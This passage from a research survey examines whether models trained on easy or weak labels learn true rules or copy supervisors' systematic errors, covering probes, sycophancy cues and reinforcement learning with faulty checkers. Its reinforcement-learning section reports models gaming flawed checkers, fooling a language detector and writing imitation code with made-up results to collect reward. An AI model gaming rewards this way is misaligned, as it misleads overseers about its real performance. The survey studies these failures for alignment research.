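GRPO transferred best to the larger graphs. Distillation and STaR also raised accuracy there, while plain fine-tuning did not. Distillation and STaR are kinds of fine-tuning too, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains. All three successful methods train the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This probably helps because larger graphs need more intermediate steps, which a model trained to give only the answer can't write out.

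In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a model on problems written as graphs and tested it on the same kind of problem in ordinary language. The model often just added up all the times, which would give 23 minutes for the cooking example. This is a clear example of a third rule, and it is correct whenever the steps have to follow one another. The researchers found it by reading the model's reasoning, since a low score alone would have looked like general inability.

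Other reinforcement-learning studies from 2026 give mixed results. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, a model trained on Rubik's Cubes with shallow scrambles, such as three rotations, could also solve cubes scrambled with four or five. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* sorted tasks by difficulty, measured by how often a 7-billion-parameter model completed them. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, a smaller model did 8.7 percentage points better after training on hard tasks than after training on easy ones.

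Training on hard tasks wasn't always better, though. In BabyAI, where a model follows instructions in a simple grid world, training on easy tasks and then hard ones beat training on easy tasks alone by 2.0 points and hard tasks alone by 3.3, so easy tasks alone beat hard tasks alone by 1.3.

*POPE* (2026) tests whether practice on easy problems helps a model find its first solutions to hard ones. A model that never solves a hard problem never earns a reward for it, so it has nothing to learn from. One model trained on 256 hard problems, and another trained on the same problems plus 256 easier ones. Each was then measured by how many hard problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress, but the model soon stopped improving and ended up solving fewer hard problems than the model trained only on hard ones.

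These results are compatible because the experiments make problems harder in different ways. A larger planning graph or a more thoroughly scrambled cube takes more steps of a familiar kind. The hard problems in *POPE* weren't longer versions of the easy ones, so solving them may have required ideas that the easy problems didn't teach.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Part of the apparent contradiction between Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues comes from what they measured. Suppose training on hard questions raises accuracy from 60% to 61% and training on easy ones raises it to 60.9%. Easy training has recovered 90% of the gap, which looks like strong transfer, but it has raised accuracy by less than one point, which looks like almost none.

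The studies also used models with different prior training. Hase and colleagues got their main results from a version of Llama 2 that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Ten solved examples could show such a model what kind of answer to give, and third-grade questions may do this as well as college ones. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from this. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that their weaker set of training solutions may have taught only the format of an answer. With those solutions, hard examples added little.

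Results also depend on how difficulty is defined. School grade and the number of reasoning steps are poor predictors of how hard a question is for a model, so a "hard" group chosen this way contains many questions that are easy for the model. Comparing only two or three groups also hides what happens at the extremes. Hase and colleagues saw signs of a decline at large gaps between training and test difficulty, which agrees with the pattern across ten bins.

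Sun and colleagues also trained on unlabeled hard questions in reinforcement learning, while Kordi and colleagues trained on a single difficulty bin. Judging solutions transferred better than producing them, and written reasoning transferred better than bare answers. Any overall figure for easy-to-hard generalization would average over these differences.

All these experiments count a wrong answer the same way, whether it is the one a human labeler would have given, the result of some other rule, or a slip. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the answer a competing rule would produce on every test problem. The simplest way is to build that rule into the experiment.

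*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes one way to demonstrate generalization failures in reinforcement learning, and contrasts them with failures of capability such as overfitting. The model starts as a mixture of policies, each with its own behavior under different conditions, and training shifts weight toward those that earn the most reward on the training problems. Rewards on easy numbers would not favor the true rule over the four-prime shortcut.

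### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. They wrote a separate rule for Bob's mistakes in each of 12 data sets. In the addition data, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

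| Statement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 45 + 32 = 77 | True | False |
| 45 + 32 = 87 | False | True |
| 45 + 32 = 79 | False | False |

The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations, using prompts with Alice's name. In those prompts the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. In prompts with Bob's name the two answers differ, so a probe that tracks the truth should still mark 45 + 32 = 77 as true, while one that tracks the model's output should mark it as false.

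They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The lower reference point was a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the upper one was a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. When the questions stayed equally hard, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between these two probes.

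In the more demanding test, the probes trained on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name and were tested on the hardest quarter with Bob's. An addition problem, for example, counts as harder when the smaller of its two numbers is larger. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.79, between reference points of 0.53 and 0.87. The share recovered varied by subject, at about 40% for science questions and 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in.

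The probes therefore mostly tracked the truth even though the model's answers did not. Probes on the middle layers generally matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give. Both were trained on the same labels, so the choice of layer helped determine which of the two rules a probe followed.

Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without using Bob's answers. They took the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on the training type of question as at the best layer. This worked well on average, but picking the layer with the highest training score could have produced a probe that copies the output.

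Probes that learn without labels didn't remove the problem. Two of these methods each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions. In a separate test, a detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. A detector like this could warn that a model has stopped answering truthfully, but it wouldn't provide the right answer.

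These results are good evidence that a model can represent the truth while giving a wrong answer, and that easy examples can help find that representation. They are weaker evidence about what a model will answer after training on easy problems. The researchers had taught each model both the correct way of answering and Bob's, and the models kept giving Bob's wrong answers throughout. Bob's mistakes also followed simple artificial rules, whereas a human supervisor's mistakes might be more closely related to how a model represents a problem.

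### When someone endorses the wrong solution

Tests on more realistic distractions are less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that try to get true answers from a language model without labels for the hard task. Some use no labels at all. The easy-to-hard method trains a probe on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger and applies it to harder questions.

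In the arithmetic test, the model has to pick the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from one correct and one incorrect option. The researchers added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

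Because the character endorses the correct solution half the time, always following the character gives an accuracy of 50%. Suppose a method has accuracy a without the cue, and follows the character on a share q of the problems. Its new accuracy is

(1 − q) · a + q · ½

If a is 80%, a drop of 10 points means that the method follows the character on a third of the problems. Some of the drop could also come from distraction, since the added text makes the prompt longer. Scoring the problems where the character is right separately from those where the character is wrong would distinguish the two causes. Distraction should lower both scores, while sycophancy should raise the score where the character is right and lower it where the character is wrong.

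The cue resembles a supervisor's opinion, but it is easier to follow because the prompt states it, whereas a model imitating a supervisor on a new problem usually has to predict what the supervisor would think. The easy-to-hard probe's training statements also included no character giving an opinion, so the probe was not trained to ignore one.

Another test used public statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. The methods predicted leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly all of them still predicted leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked about accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combine many probes, each based on one of the main directions in which the model's activations vary.

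Here the researchers could check the predictions against both sets of labels and tell that the methods were following a different rule rather than just failing. But political leaning is a third rule, not a supervisor's opinion about which statements are accurate. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the model's activations, regardless of the task in the prompt.

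They also mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed true answer. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and value judgments near the middle, so the arithmetic solutions would account for nearly all the variation in the scores. A share of about 50% would mean the method was equally confident about both kinds of statement.

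The share was below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, although some ranked the arithmetic solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). A confident score therefore did not indicate that a question had a true answer. This matters on hard problems, where a supervisor may not be able to tell a difficult question from a badly defined one. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some methods may simply have detected which data set a statement came from.

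Combining unlabeled hard examples with labeled easy ones sometimes helped, as did combining many probes, but neither helped reliably across the tests. The study covers prompting and probes but not fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how a model would answer after being fine-tuned on easy examples.

### Do models trained on easy problems repeat people's mistakes?

None of the experiments described so far trains a model on correctly labeled easy problems and then compares its wrong answers on hard ones with those of real people, though the means to do so exist. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models to simulate students with particular misconceptions. Their method generates examples of faulty reasoning and checks that each wrong answer is consistent with the supposed misconception. Models trained on these examples got better at predicting the wrong answer a misconception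 leads to, and at inferring the misconception from the answer.

So human mistakes are regular enough for a model to learn, and researchers can score a model on whether it produces a particular wrong answer. But Ross and Andreas trained their models on mistakes because they wanted realistic simulated students. Their work doesn't show whether a model would make the same mistakes after seeing only correct answers to easy problems.

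An experiment could test whether a model trained on easy problems makes the same mistakes as people on hard ones. It would collect people's answers to hard problems with known solutions, and train a model only on easy problems that the same people solved correctly. The main result would be how often the model's wrong answers to the hard problems match theirs. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, a model that errs at random picks the most common human mistake in a third of its errors, so only a higher rate would suggest a connection.

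Even a high rate of matching errors could come from a weakness that people and models share. Both may fail to carry a digit in a long sum, for example, because that step is easy to miss. Measuring the rate before and after training on easy problems would help distinguish this from imitation, because imitation learned in training should raise the rate, while a shared weakness should produce matching errors before training begins.

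The model also can't learn from the easy labels whose mistakes to copy, so if it copies a particular supervisor, it must be relying on something else, such as its earlier knowledge of people or a description in the prompt. Experimenters could therefore vary the description of the labeler. If a model called 121 prime when the prompt described a supervisor who divides by four primes, and composite when it described one who also divides by 11, inability to factor 121 would be a poor explanation for the wrong answer.

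### Which results concern the supervisor

An experiment can help show whether a model learned to give the true answer or its supervisor's answer only if the two differ and the researchers know both. The table groups the studies by the competing rule, if any, whose answers the researchers could check.

| Study | Competing rule | What the results bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess puzzles | None | Capability |
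| Hase and colleagues | None | Capability, and how well easy data replace hard data |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Capability to solve problems and to judge solutions |
| Kordi and colleagues | None | Capability at different distances from the training problems |
| Lin and colleagues, larger planning graphs | None | Capability under different training methods |
| *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and *POPE* | None | Capability after reinforcement learning |
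| Mallen and colleagues | Bob's answers, which the model itself gives | Whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output |
| Canavan and colleagues, arithmetic | A character's stated opinion | Truth against a person's opinion, when the prompt contains it |
| Canavan and colleagues, political statements | Political leaning | Truth against a third rule |
| Ross and Andreas | Students' misconceptions | Whether models can learn human mistakes from examples of them |

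## What happens when the supervisor also labels the hard problems

Suppose the supervisor who divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 labels all 999 numbers from 2 to 1000, and a model trains on every label. The training data now include hard numbers, so the source and target overlap. But the labels all follow the supervisor's rule s, and 63 of them are false, so s fits the training data better than the true rule f does.

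On easy numbers the likelihood ratio between the two rules stays at 1, but now it favors s. Suppose the learner assumes that any label has a 5% chance of being wrong. On each of the 63 numbers where the rules differ, the label in the data has a probability of 95% under s and 5% under f, so it is 19 times as probable under s. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

63 · ln 19 ≈ 185

which corresponds to odds of more than 10⁸⁰ to 1. Someone who initially thought f a trillion times as probable as s would still end up almost certain of s.

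The error bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues changes too. For a model that follows s after training on easy numbers, the distance between source and target was 2 and the disagreement between their labeling rules was 0. If the model trains on the supervisor's labels for the 880 hard numbers instead, the distance is 0 and the disagreement is 7.2%. The bound is then 7.2%, the error rate of s. This removes the difference in inputs but introduces concept shift, because the supervisor's labeling rule differs from the true one.

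### Systematic errors and random errors

Now suppose someone flips 63 of the 999 correct labels at random. The error rate is the same as before, and f again misses 63 labels. But s now misses about 118 on average, since it misses most of the flipped labels as well as most of the labels in its disagreement set. The log-likelihood favors f by about 162.

The table extends the comparison to rules that divide by every prime up to k. The supervisor's rule has k = 7, and k = 31 gives the true label for every number up to 1000.

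| Largest prime tested (k) | True mistakes | Supervisor's labels missed | Labels missed with 63 random errors, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 63 | 0 | 118 |
| 11 | 43 | 20 | 101 |
| 13 | 27 | 36 | 87 |
| 17 | 17 | 46 | 78 |
| 19 | 9 | 54 | 71 |
| 23 | 3 | 60 | 66 |
| 29 | 1 | 62 | 64 |
| 31 | 0 | 63 | 63 |

Every additional prime brings a learner closer to the truth, but it raises the training loss when the labels come from the supervisor and lowers it when the errors are random. A large model could still fit the 63 random errors, but only by memorizing them one by one, whereas the supervisor's errors come from a short rule.

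Random errors mostly increase the amount of data needed. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, the average signal in each label shrinks to a fifth (1 − 2 · 0.4), and averaging out the noise takes roughly 25 times as many examples. By contrast, more labels from the supervisor who divides by four primes would only strengthen the evidence for s.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar contrast for linear models. If a weak model's labels are the correct values plus random noise, a student trained only on them has no systematic error, though it learns less from each example than it would from correct labels. If the weak model uses a wrong coefficient, the student's expected squared error is at least the square of the weak model's bias, however many labels it trains on.

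### Simulated label errors

In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested how much the structure of the errors matters. They ran science questions through a language model and recorded its internal features. The supervisor was a linear classifier that saw only some of these features. The student saw all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct, so it must have copied many of the mistakes.

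Replacing the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones made the student substantially more accurate than its labels. When random errors were added to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 features, the student filtered them out but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, so it was roughly as accurate as that supervisor without the added errors.

Experiments with fine-tuned models had similar results. Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels in several patterns, always matching a weak model's error rate, and the outcomes varied widely. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

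In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer. They measured the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model trained on true labels. The average fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The student could copy the stated answer without working anything out, so this shows what happens when imitation is as easy as possible. A student that has to predict its supervisor's answer may copy less.

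### Why weak labels may not lead to the truth

Somerstep and colleagues analyze weak labels in their model of latent concept shift, where a language model can produce its answer in several ways and the task changes how often it uses each one. The inputs don't shift, so the supervisor labels the problems one cares about. The learner has the strong model's original outputs and the weak model's labels for the target task, but no correct target labels.

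Within this model, Somerstep and colleagues prove that training on weak labels doesn't converge to the right function. For numerical predictions, the student learns a weighted average of the strong model's original predictions and the weak labels. Suppose the right value is 10, the original model predicts 6 and the weak labels average 8. Every weighted average lies between 6 and 8, and more data only makes the estimate of that average more precise. If the weak labels averaged 13, weights of 3/7 and 4/7 would happen to give 10, but choosing those weights would require knowing the right value.

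An alternative is label refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weak labels as examples and writes new labels itself. In an example from Somerstep and colleagues, a weak model answers questions in the style of a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it wrongly names John Wayne. GPT-3.5, shown several of the weak model's answers, copies the pirate style but draws on its own knowledge to correctly name Paul Newman.

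Refinement doesn't converge to the right function either. The refined labels follow

Σ p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

where q̂(k | x) is the strong model's guess, based on the weak labels, about which k the task calls for. The answers for each k are right, but any probability on a wrong k adds an error that more data doesn't remove.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does converge. It estimates the components of the source and of the weak labels separately, matches each weak component to its nearest counterpart, and then combines the strong model's components with the target's frequencies. They acknowledge this may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The proof also assumes that each weak component is closer to its own counterpart than to any other.

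The prime-number supervisor shows why that assumption matters. Suppose a strong model can label numbers either by the true rule or by dividing by four primes. The supervisor's labels match the four-prime method exactly, so the matching step would pick that method. The procedure can recover the truth only if the weak labels, despite their errors, match the true rule better than they match any other method the model could use.

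In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Somerstep and colleagues used three small language models as supervisors and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the student. Each supervisor had first trained on good solutions. The student gained no mathematical ability from training directly on the supervisors' labels. Refinement did better, but not as well as training on answers written by the more capable GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded the tests, which may have favored students trained on its style of solution and so somewhat overstated this gap.

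### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

People who label hard problems often face material unlike what they learned on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained weak image classifiers on ordinary photographs, had them label 19 kinds of corrupted photographs, and then trained strong models on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong model was less accurate than its weak supervisor, so it added errors of its own to those it inherited.

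The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. Training starts with the examples on which all the weak models agree. RAVEN beat the best alternative methods by more than 30% on out-of-distribution tasks. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, even though it had no true labels.

This works because the weak models fail differently on unfamiliar data, so it can't correct a mistake they all share. If they all used the four-prime shortcut, RAVEN would even treat 121 as a suitable example for the start of training.

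### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the supervisor is often a checker that gives an answer a reward of 1 or 0. Let a be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − a − b

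*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes random errors of this kind. If J is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong answers, and the errors mainly slow that process. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common until they dominate.

Models can tolerate many random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It reached 75.9% when all rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome.

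An average J can also hide systematic errors. For a model whose answers are equally accurate on all hard numbers, the supervisor who divides by four primes has a = b = 7.2%, which gives a high J of about 0.86. But on 121 the supervisor always rewards "prime" and never "composite", so J is −1 there. If the theory applies to each number separately, training will make the model worse on exactly the 63 numbers in the disagreement set.

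Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Some systematic rejections of correct answers had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and another fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

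Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did more damage. One that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" stopped the model's progress early. Another that accepted any answer containing "python" drove accuracy close to zero, because the model learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result. The damage depended on how common the rewarded behavior was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

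The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. A checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one limited the model's performance. Allowing errors only above the correct answer, or only below it, rewarded fewer mistakes but gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model's estimates in one direction. The prime-number supervisor's errors also go in only one direction.

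These faults depended on how the model answered, but a supervisor's mistakes usually depend on the question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were the model's own earlier mistakes. It scored 8 to 10 percentage points below the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. During training, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, because it could easily reproduce errors it already tended to make.

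Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses from the same data. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, and removed them.

Replacing every reference answer with a random whole number did even more harm, leaving the model below its starting accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that random errors are tolerable, because correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones when 40% of rewards are reversed at random, but earn almost none when every reference answer is a random number.

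Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes, using a data set of questions that people had translated into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Training on the originals instead of the corrected versions lowered accuracy by about 6 to 12 points across several models. A method designed to compensate for random reward errors gave no consistent improvement.

The evidence for code is more mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which tests accepted some incorrect programs. Training with those tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate tests, and the model didn't exploit the gaps more over 800 training steps. Gaps in the tests do no harm if the model never learns to produce the incorrect programs that the tests accept.

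Meaningless rewards sometimes raise scores. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards improved one Qwen model by 21 points on MATH-500, compared with 29 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces such gains largely to test questions in the model's earlier training data, since random rewards had little effect on a Llama model or hurt it. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that training with meaningless rewards helps a model retrieve stored answers.

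Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in other model families too, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can strengthen useful behavior the model could already produce. In either case, the correct answers come from the model's prior abilities rather than from the rewards.

### Why strong students often beat weak supervisors

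A strong student's prior abilities can also help it overcome wrong labels. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its supervisor and a model trained on true labels. Some theories predict such gains. One of them, by Lang and colleagues, has an expansion condition that excludes systematic errors like the four-prime supervisor's.

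One reason for the gains is that a student limited to a few simple rules may be unable to fit its supervisor's particular mistakes. But limited capacity helps only if the truth is easier to represent than the supervisor's rule. For example, a model that can test only four primes per number can follow the supervisor's rule s but not the truth f.

Stopping early can also help, because students often learn the general pattern before they learn the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the step with the best true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. But finding that step requires true labels, and stopping when the student agreed most with the weak labels recovered 10 points less.

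The errors may also be hard to learn, even for a student with plenty of capacity. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting smaller models' errors when training data are limited. Adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor, reduced copying further. In the language tasks with GPT-4 as the student, this raised the recovered share from about half to nearly 80%.

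Making the student more confident can help only if it already favors the correct answer. If it labels 121 as prime with high confidence, raising that confidence will preserve the mistake. When each question stated the supervisor's answer, the confidence term recovered only about 5% of the gap, compared with around 80% on the original tasks.

Other remedies worked less well. Stronger penalties on the student's weights gave no significant improvement. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not at 70% to 80%. This filter also requires the supervisor to be less confident when it is wrong, and someone who trusts the four-prime shortcut has no reason to doubt its answer for 121.

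These protections may weaken as students grow. A larger student can represent more errors, and longer training on more labels gives it more opportunity to learn them. A student that can predict what people will say may copy human mistakes especially easily. Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues implies that a student that earns the highest possible training reward copies every learnable mistake.

Larger students copied their supervisors less, which is evidence to the contrary, but those supervisors were small language models rather than people. Burns and colleagues propose checking whether similar results hold when third-graders supervise the strongest models. That would test how students handle errors they could have learned about from human writing.

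### Easy labels only, or the supervisor's hard labels too?

Easy labels alone leave the rule undetermined, and having the supervisor label every problem determines a rule that may be wrong. A compromise is to add only the hard labels known to be reliable. For the prime-number supervisor, these are the labels on the 679 hard numbers it labels composite. The table compares the three choices for a learner that fits all its training labels exactly.

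| Training labels | Labels that s misses | Labels that f misses | Possible error rate on hard numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 easy numbers | 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| Easy numbers and the 679 hard numbers called composite | 0 | 0 | 0% to 22.8% |
| All 999 numbers | 0 | 63 | 7.2% |

The supervisor's hard labels protect against rules that work up to 120 and fail badly above it. They are worth adding if the learner would otherwise make more than 63 mistakes, but they make a learner worse if it would have found f from the easy labels alone. The compromise keeps f consistent with the labels and still excludes many bad rules. However, it gives the learner no examples of hard primes, so a model that labels everything above 120 composite would fit them too. It also requires knowing in which direction the supervisor errs.

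Training on the supervisor's hard labels also means that more expert labels are needed to correct the learner later. If the learner again expects 5% of all labels to be wrong, then after training on easy numbers alone, one expert label for 121 makes f 19 times as probable relative to s. After training on all the supervisor's labels, the learner needs 63 expert labels from the disagreement set just to return to the original odds. If the expert chooses which hard numbers to label at random, that requires 880 labels on average, as many as there are hard numbers.

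The learner needs fewer expert labels if it is told which labels came from the expert. If it expects only one expert label in a thousand to be wrong, 27 expert labels from the disagreement set are enough to outweigh the supervisor's 63 errors. An expert who draws only from the numbers that the supervisor calls prime would need to label about 86 of them, on average, to find 27 in the disagreement set.
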